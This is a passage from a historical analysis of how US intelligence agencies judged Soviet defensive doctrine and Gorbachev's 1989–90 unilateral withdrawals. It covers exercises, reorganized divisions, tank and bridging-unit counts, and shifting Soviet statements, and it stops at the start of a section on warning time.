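A defensive opening was also a natural way to begin an offensive. The agencies believed that Soviet forces in the forward area would shield the mobilization of the rest of the army in a crisis, and that these forces needed at least two to three weeks to prepare for a sustained attack. Akhromeyev's three weeks on the defensive roughly matched that preparation time. He may have meant what he said, but an army that planned to defend until its reinforcements arrived and then attack could honestly have made the same promise. Blackwill and Legro wrote that the declared "defensive"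 doctrine still included a decisive counteroffensive after the defensive period.

Observers could not sort individual drills into offensive and defensive ones. Practising river crossings looks like preparation for an invasion, but a defending army also has to cross rivers to supply its front line, retreat or counterattack. For this reason, Blackwill and Legro concluded that a ban on offensive exercises would not work. They thought that one could classify a whole scenario as offensive or defensive, but not the activities within it. Foreign observers saw only selected episodes, so they were poorly placed to judge the whole scenario.

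The Soviet hosts were also used to scripting exercises, deciding in advance how they would unfold, how they would end, and which "sample" decisions commanders were supposed to reach. A Soviet defector described soldiers walking through their movements before performing them with weapons. According to the CIA's informant, the Pact had previously disguised rehearsals for landings on the Danish islands so that foreign intelligence would think its navies and armies were practicing to defend their own coast.

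This precedent shows that the Pact could mislead outsiders about one exercise. Misleading them about all its exercises for years would have been much harder, because the Soviet army also used exercises to teach its allies. East European officers treated the scenarios, and especially the critiques afterward, as the most current official statement of Soviet doctrine, and could cite them like a manual. If Moscow had filled its whole program with sham defensive exercises, it would have taught its allies to fight a war it did not intend to fight. A lasting change across the whole program would therefore have been fairly good evidence that the doctrine was genuine, unlike a few displays for visitors.

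Exercises could also be smaller and fewer for reasons unrelated to doctrine. Between 1969 and 1981 Poland held a front-level exercise every two years, although Moscow wanted one a year. It also held only about half as many army- and division-level exercises as the Soviet norm required, because they were expensive and large training areas were scarce. Poland's war plan remained thoroughly offensive throughout this period.

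NATO was also cutting back its exercises. The West German army planned to reduce its exercises of brigade size or larger from 21 in 1987 to fewer than 10 in 1990. The United States was scaling down REFORGER, the annual exercise in which American troops flew to Germany to practice reinforcing it. West Germans were tired of the damage and noise, and the Soviet threat seemed to be shrinking. NATO made these cuts without changing its defensive strategy, so a smaller Soviet program did not prove that Soviet strategy had changed.

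The Pact's proposals for limiting exercises are better evidence of what Moscow and its allies were willing to give up. In March 1989, four East European governments proposed that no country should host more than two exercises with over 25,000 troops in a year. Blackwill and Legro checked this limit against the record for 1987 and 1988. NATO would have had to cancel seven of its twelve large exercises, because it held nearly all of them in West Germany. The Pact could spread its own across several countries and would not have had to cancel any, so it could have made this offer whether its intentions were hostile or peaceful.

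Blackwill and Legro wanted instead to lower the 13,000-troop threshold and allow more inspections, so that Western governments could see the division-level training that the existing rules missed. They also noted that the Soviet army had seldom rehearsed the huge supply effort needed for an invasion, partly because it kept large stocks close to the front. An exception was the 1968 exercise Neman, when it called up reservists, mobilized civilian resources and moved troops across Poland before invading Czechoslovakia. As Soviet troops left Eastern Europe, any future attack would depend more on bringing men and supplies forward. A new series of large supply exercises would therefore have been an alarming sign, even if every combat unit was practicing defense.

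The best evidence that the doctrine was genuine would have been the disappearance of the deep counteroffensive from staff exercises over several years, since Soviet and allied commanders practiced it there. Western observers had no right to attend these exercises, and historians got access to the internal papers of Pact exercises such as Shchit-88 and Vltava-89 only later.

The US agencies never gave exercises much weight in their judgment. In February 1989 they still expected the Soviets to prefer the offensive in wartime, despite a decade of growing defensive training. By April 1990 they were readier to believe in a defensive reorientation because of the cuts already under way and the larger ones Moscow had proposed in the CFE talks. The General Staff could rewrite an exercise program within a year, but rebuilding disbanded tank regiments would take much longer.

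## Did the reorganized divisions and air regiments lose the ability to attack?

Gorbachev had promised that the Soviet divisions left in Eastern Europe would become defensive. By the autumn of 1989, Western analysts could see that the army was replacing a tank regiment in each division with a motorized rifle regiment, which consists mostly of infantry in armored vehicles. The National Intelligence Council's April 1990 memorandum, *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact*, gives the fullest account. The US agencies thought that about two thirds of the 27 Soviet divisions still in the forward area at the end of 1989 were probably going through the change. Under Gorbachev's original plan, 24 of the 30 divisions there in 1988 would remain.

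### The new divisions

| | Tank division, before | Tank division, after | Motorized rifle division, before | Motorized rifle division, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank regiments | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Motorized rifle regiments | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tanks | 319 or 363 | 250 | 260 or 277 | 155 |
| Armored troop carriers | 251 | 340 to 432 | 455 | 655 |
| Guns in an artillery battalion | 18 | 24 | 18 | 24 |

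In the reorganization, a tank division lost between 22 and 31 percent of its tanks, and a motorized rifle division lost 40 to 44 percent. The agencies gave a range for the tank division's troop carriers, probably because they could not yet tell whether its rifle regiments would have two infantry battalions or three. They also thought the army was adding a third artillery battalion to each tank division's artillery regiment.

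Phillip Karber, an executive at the defense contractor BDM International, calculated how replacing one regiment with another changed a division. His figures are in the House Armed Services Committee's *Status of the Soviet Union's Unilateral Force Reductions* (1989), a report on a visit by members of Congress to Soviet units that August.

| | Tank regiment removed | Motorized rifle regiment added | Change |
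|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 94 | 31 | −63 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 42 | 129 | +87 |
| Self-propelled howitzers | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Heavy mortars | 6 | 18 | +12 |
| Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles | 12 | 30 | +18 |
| Troops | 1,575 | 2,225 | +650 |

The divisions that stayed got much of their additional infantry and artillery from the departing tank divisions, which left most of their troop carriers and guns behind. The army still had to bring more from the Soviet Union. In a memorandum of November 1989, which the CIA later published, the agencies estimated that the forces in East Germany alone needed another 1,800 troop carriers, 400 artillery pieces and 200 antitank guns. About 450 carriers, 100 artillery pieces and 100 antitank guns had arrived. The army there had sent away almost 2,000 tanks but had received only about a quarter of the carriers and artillery that would partly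 make up for them.

Soviet officers described the artillery inaccurately. In February 1989 Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, wrote that divisions would lose 30 to 35 percent of their tanks, artillery and river-crossing equipment. His figure was roughly right for tanks, but the artillery was growing. In August General Vladimir Lobov, the Warsaw Pact's chief of staff, told the visiting members of Congress that a tank division's artillery would not change, although other Soviet officers suggested otherwise to them. Analysts therefore had to rely on their own equipment counts, which showed a division with fewer tanks and more of nearly everything else.

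### Why scattered tanks make a breakthrough harder

To break through a prepared defense, an attacker must gather far more strength on a narrow stretch of front than the defender has there, then push a large armored force through the gap before the defender can close it. Tanks suit both tasks because they can advance under fire that would destroy a troop carrier. They do this best in large groups, since a defender can usually stop a few at a time.

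A tank regiment has 94 tanks that train together under one commander. A motorized rifle regiment has 31, in a single battalion that supports the regiment's infantry. Without a tank regiment, a division commander who wanted to mass tanks would have to take these battalions from several regiments and put them under a headquarters that did not normally control them, leaving the infantry without tank support. He could do this, but it would take time and he might lose surprise.

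The old tank division had 282 of its 319 tanks in tank regiments, and the new one had 188 of 250. In a motorized rifle division, the number of tanks in tank regiments fell from 94 to none. The agencies expected the Soviet forces in East Germany to have seven tank divisions and eight motorized rifle divisions at the end of 1990, after four tank divisions had left. Those figures imply that the number of tank regiments there would fall from 41 to 14. The number of tanks in the forward area was to fall by half, but the number of tank regiments, the large armored groups that an attack would use, was to fall by about two thirds.

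The agencies therefore wrote in November that the divisions' capabilities would change more than a count of their weapons suggested. By April they considered the new motorized rifle divisions well suited to defense but not designed for large attacks, or even large counterattacks. Soviet officers had not given up the counteroffensive, however. In August 1989, instructors at the General Staff's academy in Moscow showed the visiting members of Congress an exercise to illustrate the new doctrine. If a first counterstrike did not restore the border, the defenders would gather all the units of the front for a stronger one, which the instructors said one could call a counteroffensive. They also said that they had no plans for ground forces to cross the border. The visitors did not believe them, but a motorized rifle division without a tank regiment would have been poorly suited to a drive into West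 Germany, whatever the instructors intended.

The National Intelligence Council thought, however, that the tank divisions kept "substantial offensive punch" even though they were now better at holding ground. The Soviet army was equipping its remaining forces in East Germany entirely with modern T-80s, and the tanks it withdrew were mostly older T-64s. The T-64 was still a fully capable tank, so this was a real loss, but the number of the most modern tanks in the forward area did not fall.

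### Could infantry and guns replace the tanks?

Edward Warner, an analyst at RAND, told the House committee in September 1989 that he and his colleagues thought the new divisions would be equally good at attack and defense. NATO had filled its forward positions with antitank weapons, which were more dangerous to massed tanks than to infantry on foot. Soviet infantry could leave its vehicles and fight through those positions, supported by tanks and concentrated artillery, and the remaining tank divisions could then advance quickly through the gap. On this view, a division with more infantry and guns might be better at the hardest part of an attack.

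Soviet officers may have agreed with him. *The Cutting Edge*, a CIA study of Soviet mechanized infantry, reported that classified Soviet writings treated a motorized rifle division as at least as powerful as a tank division. But the division in those writings probably still had its own tank regiment, so they do not prove that Soviet officers would have rated the reorganized division as highly.

In October 1989 the US agencies wrote that even a large addition of well-equipped infantry would not fully replace the striking power lost with the tanks. They noted that infantry fighting vehicles, though effective, "are not tanks". These vehicles carry a gun and can keep up with tanks, but have much thinner armor. Artillery can destroy or suppress a defense from a distance, but it cannot take ground or drive deep into the enemy's rear.

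Warner and the agencies were partly describing different phases of an attack. Soviet planners had come to expect that they would have to fight through a strong defense, and an infantry-heavy army may be no worse at that. It could still be much worse at the fast advance afterward, which NATO had most reason to fear. Warner himself believed that the cuts would make an attack at short notice prohibitively risky for Moscow.

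### Adding up the score

Soviet staff officers tried to measure such trade-offs by calculating a force's combat potential, and the US agencies copied the method to guess how the balance would look from Moscow. An analyst gives one type of weapon a score of 1, scores every other type against it, multiplies each score by the number of weapons of that type, and adds up the results. The scores can differ for attack and defense, and most American specialists thought that a modern tank should score higher in attack than in defense.

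For the forces in East Germany, the agencies compared the reorganized army of 1991 with the one they would have expected without Gorbachev's cuts. Tanks would have supplied over half of the offensive score without the cuts, but less than 40 percent with them. The agencies also found that the total score would be lower in 1991 than in 1988, even though the army was modernizing some of its equipment. The tanks' smaller share alone would not show that the force was weaker, because adding guns would also reduce that share.

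Warner and Karber used similar methods to estimate for the House committee how much the cuts would reduce the combat potential of all Soviet ground forces in Eastern Europe. Warner calculated a loss of 20 to 25 percent, and Karber 10 to 20 percent. They thought their estimates differed partly because they scored weapons differently and partly because Warner expected about 1,800 more infantry vehicles to arrive from the Soviet Union, while Karber expected about 2,500. The committee reported a loss of about 30 percent in offensive capability alone.

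Warner probably overstated the loss, because he had assumed that the army would not enlarge its artillery. The agencies were already finding that it was doing so, and his scoring method ranked modern self-propelled guns almost as high as tanks. In Karber's worst case, the army enlarged its artillery and replaced all its wheeled troop carriers with better-armed tracked ones, and the forces in Eastern Europe did no more than regain their mid-1988 strength. This case looked unlikely, at least for the near future, because the agencies found in April 1990 that two of the four rifle regiments in each reorganized motorized rifle division still had wheeled carriers. Karber also calculated that without the cuts, continued modernization could have made the Soviet force 30 percent stronger.

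These figures depend heavily on the scores the analyst assigns to each weapon. Suppose, with invented scores, that a tank is worth 1 and a troop carrier 0.4. A motorized rifle division with 260 tanks and 455 carriers then scores 442, and the reorganized division, with 155 tanks and 655 carriers, scores 417, a fall of 6 percent. If a carrier is worth 0.6 instead, the score rises from 533 to 548 with the reorganization.

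NATO had no agreed view on whether the reorganized units had lost the ability to attack. In a paper in *NATO-Warsaw Pact Conventional Force Balance* (1988), a collection from GAO, Congress's audit office, Leonard Sullivan and his coauthors wrote that the alliance had no accepted way to weight different weapons. An assessor, they wrote, would somehow have to judge the relative value of an old Polish tank and a new British strike aircraft. Moscow had proposed trading its tanks for Western aircraft at 20 to 40 tanks per aircraft, a range too wide for such calculations to settle much.

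A total score also leaves out much of what decides a battle. Sullivan and his coauthors wanted assessors to consider the troops' skill and to look at weapons in the context of their units, the terrain and the opposing forces. The scores could not show the effect of splitting up the tanks, because 94 tanks in one regiment score the same as 94 spread over three. But the agencies wanted to know whether Soviet planners would expect to win, and for that purpose the Soviet score they used could be more useful than an ordinary American one, even if it measured fighting power badly.

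### Manning

A smaller force could have become more dangerous if Moscow had kept it at full strength, because it could then have attacked without waiting for reservists. The agencies listed this as an open question in October 1989 and judged it unlikely a month later. The new rifle regiments needed more soldiers than the tank regiments they replaced, while Gorbachev had promised to withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe, so the divisions in East Germany would probably stay at about 85 percent of their wartime strength.

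The shortage of men in the reorganized divisions was better evidence of a reduced threat than many Soviet statements about doctrine. If Moscow had wanted to keep a force for quick attacks while appearing to disarm, it could have filled the remaining divisions with men from the ones it was disbanding. Instead, it was giving divisions that already lacked men a structure that required even more. The shortage could also have come from the need to save money and manpower, so it is stronger evidence of what the divisions could do than of what Soviet leaders wanted.

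### Aircraft

The air forces kept more of their ability to attack than the divisions did. According to the April memorandum, Moscow planned to withdraw about 320 combat aircraft from the forward area, a fifth of those stationed there. The air force disbanded few units. Instead it took an average of about ten aircraft from each regiment and gave the most modern of them to regiments that were retiring older types. The number of aircraft opposite NATO was to fall by about 17 percent.

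The change in East Germany looked defensive. Ground-attack regiments had outnumbered fighter regiments there, and the two were now more nearly balanced. The Soviets also moved half of the Su-24 Fencer light bombers in the forward area back to the western Soviet Union. The agencies thought the new arrangement would defend better against a surprise NATO air offensive.

Across the region facing NATO's center, including the western Soviet Union, the mix of aircraft shifted toward ground attack, and the number able to strike deep behind the front did not change. The Su-24s had moved from East Germany to elsewhere in the region, and the agencies noted that they could return quickly. A withdrawn tank regiment, by contrast, would need trains to return. The November memorandum concluded that the reorganization would not further weaken the Soviet ability to conduct offensive air operations.

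The agencies also calculated combat potential for the air forces. They thought Soviet planners would see a modest shift in NATO's favor in Central Europe that left rough parity intact, and would expect modernization to make up most of the loss by the late 1990s. Senior Soviet officers had insisted on keeping approximate parity in the air, which probably helps explain why the air forces gave up less.

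The Soviet Union still had the aircraft for the massed opening strikes on NATO's airfields that its officers had studied in the 1970s. Keeping these bombers did not prove hostile intent, because an army that expected NATO to attack first would also have wanted to hit those airfields. Once the bombers had moved east, NATO could watch for their sudden return as a sign of trouble.

### Would the General Staff have done this anyway?

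The Soviet army might have reorganized in much the same way whatever its intentions, because its planners had noticed that tank-heavy formations were becoming more vulnerable to NATO's antitank weapons. The CIA reported that the army had been adding infantry battalions and artillery to its tank regiments since the mid-1970s. Between the late 1970s and 1984, the army reorganized 36 divisions to combine tanks, infantry and artillery more closely. Christopher Donnelly, a British specialist on the Soviet army, thought it would have moved to fewer tanks and more infantry, artillery and antitank weapons whatever Gorbachev did.

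The history supports his claim about the infantry and guns but not about the tanks. In the reorganizations before 1985, the army enlarged its divisions by keeping its tanks and adding everything else. Soviet factories built about 3,000 tanks in 1985 and 3,500 in 1988, which is hard to explain if the General Staff was planning to cut its tank force sharply. Its chief, Akhromeyev, repeatedly opposed unilateral cuts during 1988. The agencies found that the army changed its plans for expanding its tank forces only after Gorbachev's speech in December. Without Gorbachev's intervention, the General Staff would probably have added more infantry and guns to the tanks it already had.

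The new divisions therefore seem to have come from two decisions. Gorbachev ordered the tanks out, and the agencies believed he then gave the General Staff considerable freedom to organize what remained. The officers used that freedom to keep as much fighting power as they could, and filled the gaps with the infantry and artillery they had wanted anyway. The agencies wrote in October that most of what the army was doing made military sense, and that they would have expected much of it.

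The added infantry is weak evidence that the General Staff had adopted a defensive doctrine, because an army that still planned to attack would also have wanted it. The loss of tanks is stronger evidence, since the officers had resisted it and it made their long-planned attack harder to carry out. But it mainly shows that Gorbachev could overrule them, not that they had changed their minds about how to fight, and he may simply have needed the money.

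The divisions inside the Soviet Union offered a better test of the General Staff's intentions. According to the agencies, the General Staff's answer to NATO's antitank weapons was to put more infantry and artillery in front, with tank forces behind them. An army that still planned to attack in this way could accept infantry-heavy divisions in East Germany as long as it kept tank-heavy ones in the western Soviet Union to follow them. In August 1989 the visiting members of Congress saw a motorized rifle division at Yavorov, near the Polish border, that the army had not yet reorganized. Its officers said nobody had told them what its new structure would be. By the following spring the agencies thought the army was reorganizing at most four divisions in the Soviet Union. They still expected that in any large attack, tank-heavy forces from the western Soviet Union would supply most of the striking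 power the forward divisions had lost.

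## Did the bridging units, assault units and tanks leave as promised?

The reorganized divisions could still join a large attack if tanks came back from the Soviet Union and engineers could get them over West Germany's rivers. Gorbachev had promised to make both harder. In October 1989 the US National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawal*, a memorandum the CIA later published, checked his promises item by item. It found that about half of the promised tanks and a smaller share of the river-crossing units had left Eastern Europe, and that the Soviet army was keeping many of the tanks its spokesmen had said it would destroy.

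### Why the crossing and assault units mattered

A Soviet army driving west would have had to cross the Weser in the north or the Main farther south, and then the Rhine. It could expect NATO to blow up bridges in its path. Most Soviet infantry vehicles could float across rivers, but tanks needed a bridge, a ferry or a riverbed they could drive across. Assault crossing units brought up the ferries and floating bridges. Air assault units could make that unnecessary by seizing a bridge and holding it until the tanks arrived.

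The location of bridging units reveals more about an army's plans than their presence does, since a defending army also needs some bridges. An army that means to reach the Rhine quickly needs these units just behind its leading tanks, while one that means to hold East Germany can keep most of them well to the rear.

The agencies counted only seven assault crossing units and eight air assault units in Eastern Europe, where the Soviet Union had about 600,000 troops. Sending them home would save very little money, so the need for savings does not explain this promise well. Gorbachev also specified, in the text printed by the Los Angeles Times, that the crossing units would leave "with their weapons and combat equipment".

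The forward area would still have had crossing equipment after these units left, because the divisions had some of their own and, according to Moiseyev, would keep about two thirds of it.

### The count in Eastern Europe

The council compared what Gorbachev had promised to remove by January 1991 with what Soviet spokesmen said had left by 1 August 1989 and what US analysts thought had left by 1 September.

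| | Promised | Soviet claim | US count | Share of promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank divisions | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Tanks | 5,300 | 2,700 to 3,100 | 2,700 to 2,800 | 51 to 53% |
| Combat aircraft | 260 to 321 | 120 to 162 | 180 | 56 to 69% |
| Air assault units | 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Assault crossing units | 7 | 2 | 2 | 29% |
| Artillery | No figure | 690 to 700 | 36 rocket launchers | None given |
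| Troops | 50,000 | 31,800 | None given | None given |

Some of the Soviet claims covered everything withdrawn from "abroad", which probably included Mongolia, so they are not strictly comparable with the American figures. The two sides' figures agreed well where they were most comparable. According to the House Armed Services Committee, a member of a Soviet group monitoring the withdrawals told visiting members of Congress on 8 August that 2,714 tanks had left Eastern Europe. That number fell within the American estimate. The Americans thought that more aircraft had left than Moscow claimed, although their count was a month later.

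The two sides' artillery figures did not match. Soviet spokesmen claimed that about 700 guns had returned to the Soviet Union, 169 of them from East Germany. American analysts had seen 36 multiple rocket launchers on railcars, apparently leaving East Germany, and thought that most or all of the self-propelled guns had stayed. The spokesmen were exaggerating a withdrawal that Gorbachev had not promised. His pledge to cut 8,500 guns covered the whole Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone and did not require any to come from Eastern Europe.

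Moscow was slower to remove the crossing units and their equipment than anything else on the list. Only two of the seven units had gone, and some of their equipment had apparently passed to units that stayed in East Germany. An army planning a quick advance would least want to give up this kind of equipment. The withdrawal of air assault units had gone further. Four battalions had left, and the agencies thought that a whole air assault brigade was also leaving its base at Cottbus and that the army had probably dropped it from its forces in East Germany.

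The shortfall is less alarming than it looks because so few units were involved. Two more departures would have raised the share that left from 29 to 57 percent. Keeping some of the equipment is also consistent with how the army treated nearly everything except tanks, and a defender has some use for it. But the House committee, relying on press reports, wrote that about half of the crossing and assault units had left, so members of Congress had a more favorable picture of this evidence than the agencies did.

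When the agencies counted again in January 1990, halfway through Gorbachev's two years, the figures for Eastern Europe had hardly changed. They still found that three tank divisions, four air assault units and two crossing units had gone, and they estimated that 2,600 to 2,775 tanks had left, slightly below their September estimate. The lack of change was consistent with Moscow's schedule, which called for three divisions to leave in 1989. All three had gone by September, and the agencies described the first phase of the program as complete. They expected the program to finish on time. But five crossing units still had to leave within a year, and the agencies now wrote that "some" river-crossing and air assault units would go, whereas their October table had listed all of them.

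### What a "withdrawn" division left behind

On 7 August 1989 the members of Congress visited a Soviet motorized rifle regiment at Wünsdorf, south of Berlin. Their hosts said the army had already reorganized it for defense. The visitors worked out that the regiment had belonged to the 32nd Guards Tank Division, one of the divisions Moscow had announced as withdrawn.

Each departing tank division exchanged its one motorized rifle regiment for a tank regiment from a division that was staying. For the two divisions withdrawn from East Germany, the agencies confirmed that all the tanks had left, along with an air defense regiment, a reconnaissance battalion and a rocket launcher battalion from each, but most of the rest stayed.

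The committee acknowledged that this exchange had an advantage for NATO. A tank division leaving intact would have taken about 320 tanks with it, while the exchange sent home four tank regiments with about 375. Soviet General Staff officers said the reason was practical, since every remaining division was due to receive another rifle regiment and it made little sense to ship rifle regiments to the Soviet Union and then ship others back. General Lobov told the visitors that the army had to start watching its money.

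The explanation is plausible, but it contradicted what the army had told the West. In December 1988 Major General Lebedev of the General Staff had said that entire units would leave with their equipment. The Soviet news agency's military analyst said the army would disband the six divisions rather than deploy them elsewhere. Spokesmen had also promised to withdraw six independent tank regiments, but had not mentioned that independent motorized rifle regiments would replace them. In each case the tanks did leave, but the Soviet side did not say what stayed or arrived.

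### What would become of the tanks?

Gorbachev said at the United Nations that he would withdraw the tanks, but he did not say what he would do with them. This mattered because tanks put into storage or moved to other units could come back. Soviet spokesmen soon said what would happen to the tanks, but they changed their account over the next seven months.

Lebedev said on 22 December 1988 that the army would scrap much of the withdrawn equipment, including tanks of the latest models. On 16 January 1989 Marshal Akhromeyev, who had just stepped down as chief of the General Staff, said that all 5,000 tanks leaving Eastern Europe would be destroyed. The next day Marshal Kulikov said that the withdrawn forces would not go to the western military districts, the parts of the Soviet Union closest to NATO. On 18 January Gorbachev announced that half of the 10,000 tanks would be destroyed and the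 other half converted to civilian use.

By spring, Soviet officers were saying that some of the tanks would be stored or put to other uses rather than destroyed. General Snetkov, who commanded the Soviet forces in East Germany, said in April that his tanks were going beyond the Urals and that some would be mothballed. In early May his chief of staff said that 1,000 tanks were already there and would be turned into bulldozers. A week later Colonel General Chervov of the General Staff repeated the promise to destroy 5,000 and said that the rest would be used as towing vehicles or targets for firing practice.

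On 19 May Moiseyev said that Moscow reserved the option to keep equipment withdrawn from Eastern Europe instead of destroying it. On 3 July Yazov, the defense minister, confirmed that the army was using some withdrawn tanks to improve units in the Soviet Union, mothballing others, and destroying "old" tanks from the 1950s and 1960s. Another General Staff officer said the same day that 5,000 tanks would go for scrap in 1989. He gave the example of the T-10, a heavy tank that was no use for civilian work.

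In January the Soviet Union promised to destroy the tanks that faced NATO. By July it was promising to destroy other, older tanks instead. The number had barely changed, so a reader who followed only the totals could have missed the switch.

The agencies found that the new account was closer to the truth. Analysts had traced the withdrawn T-64s to units and bases in the Soviet Union, where the tanks replaced T-10s, T-54s, T-55s and the oldest T-64s. These older tanks had spent years in depots or in cadre units, which reservists would fill in wartime. There was also evidence that Moscow planned to store a significant number of tanks east of the Urals, a practice that would cause a dispute over the CFE treaty a year later. The agencies expected virtually all the tanks the army destroyed to be older models that had never been stationed opposite NATO.

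It made sense for an army ordered to give up 10,000 tanks to give up older ones and keep the newer ones. The navy also disposed of its old equipment. In 1989 it sent 46 ships and submarines to foreign scrapyards, all but one of them at least 30 years old, although Gorbachev had not promised this at the United Nations. But the army's choice made the tank cut less valuable to NATO. Each T-64 that went to a cadre division in the western Soviet Union made the forces in East Germany a little less threatening, but it also made that division stronger once mobilized.

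New production could also have offset some of the cut. Akhromeyev told the House committee in July 1989 that factories would build 1,700 tanks that year, less than half the 1988 figure. In September Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary, said publicly that Soviet tank production was falling, but the committee still did not know by how much.

### Slower progress in the whole zone

A tank that moved from East Germany to Ukraine counted toward the promise to withdraw tanks from Eastern Europe, but not toward the larger promise to remove 10,000 tanks altogether from the force between the Atlantic and the Urals. The agencies therefore kept a separate count for each promise.

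| Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone | Promised by January 1991 | Reduced by September 1989 | Reduced by January 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,600 (16%) | 3,260 (33%) |
| Artillery | 8,500 | 1,400 (16%) | 2,120 (25%) |
| Combat aircraft | 800 | 530 (66%) | 580 (73%) |
| Divisions disbanded or deactivated | Up to half of 144 | 20 | 19 |

By the halfway point, only about a third of the promised tanks and a quarter of the artillery had left the force, though tank removals had sped up, with the total roughly doubling in four months. Soviet spokesmen added the pledge to disband half of the divisions after Gorbachev's United Nations speech, and the agencies counted it separately from his commitments. The fall from 20 to 19 divisions between two counts is not meaningful, because these numbers were estimates that analysts revised.

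Progress was also slow east of the Urals, where Moscow had promised to remove 15 divisions from the "eastern" Soviet Union without defining the term. Analysts judged that promise a third complete if they counted forces that had returned from Afghanistan, and 13 percent complete if they did not. Those forces had come home for other reasons, so the lower figure better measures the effect of Gorbachev's new policy there. Withdrawals from Mongolia were further along, with about half of the promised tanks gone by January 1990.

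### What the analysts could and could not see

The evidence was best in East Germany, where Western military missions could follow Soviet units. The congressional delegation heard from an American mission officer in West Berlin before it crossed the border. Tanks leave by rail and are hard to hide, and a garrison that has lost 300 of them looks different. The agencies could therefore tell which regiments had gone, identify the tank types and check Soviet claims.

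Analysts knew less about the withdrawal from Hungary. The 13th Guards Tank Division had left its garrisons there, but analysts had found only its tanks at bases in the Soviet Union and did not know where the rest of the division had gone. They did not estimate how many soldiers had been withdrawn, presumably because soldiers are harder to track than tanks. Soviet sources gave the visitors a figure of 24,509 and elsewhere claimed 31,800, which probably included soldiers withdrawn from Mongolia.

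Analysts knew much less about what was happening inside the Soviet Union. They had established that 1,600 older tanks were missing from units that were closing down in the western part of the country, but they could not account for most of them. The tanks might have been melted down or stored. The army said that a steelworks at Chelyabinsk was melting down tanks, but in the autumn of 1989 the House committee found no sign that large-scale destruction or conversion had begun. The agencies also had not confirmed that any of the withdrawn aircraft had been scrapped. A Soviet officer had said that some would be used as flying targets and others stored.

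On 10 August, at Sarny in Ukraine, the visitors saw Soviet crews destroy a launcher for an SS-20 missile while American inspectors watched, as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required. This was better evidence than Moscow had to provide for its tank cuts. Gorbachev had made the 1988 cuts unilaterally, so nothing required Moscow to let anyone watch it cut up a tank, and, as the council noted, he could change the cuts as he went along.

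The committee therefore distinguished between moving tanks east, which lengthens the time an attacker needs to prepare, and destroying them, which weakens even a fully mobilized army for the years it takes to replace them. It thought NATO could begin to reconsider its own forces in light of the withdrawals from Eastern Europe, which it could see, but should do nothing yet in response to the cuts inside the Soviet Union. It also warned against any step that would be harder to reverse than what the other side was doing. This advice seems right, and it meant NATO could respond before deciding whether Moscow was sincere.

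### Why the agencies still called the withdrawal real

Despite the rifle regiments left behind, the recycled tanks and the changing stories, the National Intelligence Council judged in October that "the Soviet withdrawal is real" and would weaken Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. Representatives of the CIA and the DIA had coordinated the text, which contains no dissent, even though the DIA's director had been the most cautious agency head in February.

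The main reason was that the forward area was to lose 24 of its 120 tank and motorized rifle regiments and half its tanks. The Soviets could rearrange the remaining forces, but that would not restore the lost regiments. The number of the most modern tanks there had also not risen, as it should have if Moscow had been using the withdrawal as cover for a buildup.

The allies' behavior also suggested that the Soviet cuts were genuine. The agencies had earlier seen indications that if Moscow ever cut its forces unilaterally, it would make its allies fill the gap. Instead, every ally except Romania announced its own cuts, totaling 81,300 troops and 2,751 tanks, almost certainly with Soviet approval. Most of those tanks were old, so the military loss was modest, but Moscow would hardly have encouraged the cuts if it had wanted to keep its offensive strength while appearing to disarm.

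The agencies also considered whether Gorbachev had reason to cheat. He wanted a CFE agreement that would let him cut further, save money and reduce NATO's forces too. The agencies did not think he would risk the agreement for a short-term military advantage that the West would almost certainly discover quickly. This argument is strong for Eastern Europe but weaker for the Soviet interior, where the analysts could not find 1,600 tanks.

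The House committee considered two explanations for the misleading statements. Soviet officers might have been deliberately deceiving the West to make the withdrawals look better than they were. Or the General Staff might have been working out how to limit the damage after Gorbachev overruled it, so that spokesmen described plans that later changed. Several of the experts who accompanied the delegation preferred the second explanation. The agencies in effect did too, since they attributed the inconsistencies to adjustments the General Staff made along the way.

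The agencies were probably mostly right that this was not a coordinated deception. The statements contradicted one another from week to week, and a planned effort should have been more consistent. The hosts at Wünsdorf also showed the visitors the regiment that gave the arrangement away. But the agencies were a little generous in blaming "subsequent spokesmen" for the promises the army was not keeping, because Gorbachev was one of those spokesmen. He had announced the destruction and conversion of the tanks himself in January. Either his generals had not told him what they intended or he had spoken before they decided.

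The agencies used "real" to mean only that forces were leaving and that the remaining ones would be less able to attack. In the same passage, the council wrote that everything its analysts saw was consistent with Gorbachev's aims, which included persuading NATO to relax its defense efforts. Bush administration officials could therefore use the memorandum in different ways. According to historians who reprinted an excerpt of the National Intelligence Council (1989) text for teaching, it supported those who thought Gorbachev was committed to change, but its account of a smaller, more modern Soviet force gave pause to those who wanted to cut American defenses.

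### From a partial withdrawal to a complete one

Events in Eastern Europe made the scorecards out of date within a few months. Communist governments lost power across the region in late 1989, and by the spring of 1990 Moscow had agreed to remove all its troops from Czechoslovakia and Hungary by mid-1991. The CIA and the other agencies calculated in April that this would nearly double the withdrawal Gorbachev had announced, from six divisions to at least eleven.

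All Soviet troops and equipment had to leave those two countries, so it no longer mattered which regiment an armored vehicle had belonged to or whether a crossing unit had left its bridges behind. Moscow could not quietly adjust these withdrawals as it had those of 1989, because it had made agreements with governments that would notice any troops who stayed. The agencies expected the Soviet army to change its reorganization plans again as a result.

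The complete withdrawals are poor evidence about Soviet military doctrine, because the General Staff had not chosen them and the new governments wanted the troops out. They are much better evidence that Moscow was not just buying time. Soviet leaders planning to return to their old policy once the economy recovered could have moved T-64s back to East Germany by train, but they could not have put an army back into Hungary without invading. Soviet troops began leaving Hungary in March 1990, and the last left on 19 June 1991.

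## How much more warning of an attack could NATO expect?

NATO's commanders cared about the departing regiments mainly because the Soviet army would need time to replace them. In September 1989 the US agencies updated their 1984 estimate of how a war in Europe might begin, in a memorandum that the CIA has since published in part. They calculated, in days, how long the Warsaw Pact would need to prepare an attack (preparation time) and how much of that time NATO would have left once it detected the preparations (warning time).

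Time mattered because both sides could bring in reinforcements. The CIA's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984) reported that Pact planners thought the United States could fly in six divisions and 60 squadrons of combat aircraft within 10 days, and NATO as a whole could add about 50 divisions within 30 days. An attacker that took six weeks to prepare instead of two would have more troops but would also face a much larger defense.

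### The attack options

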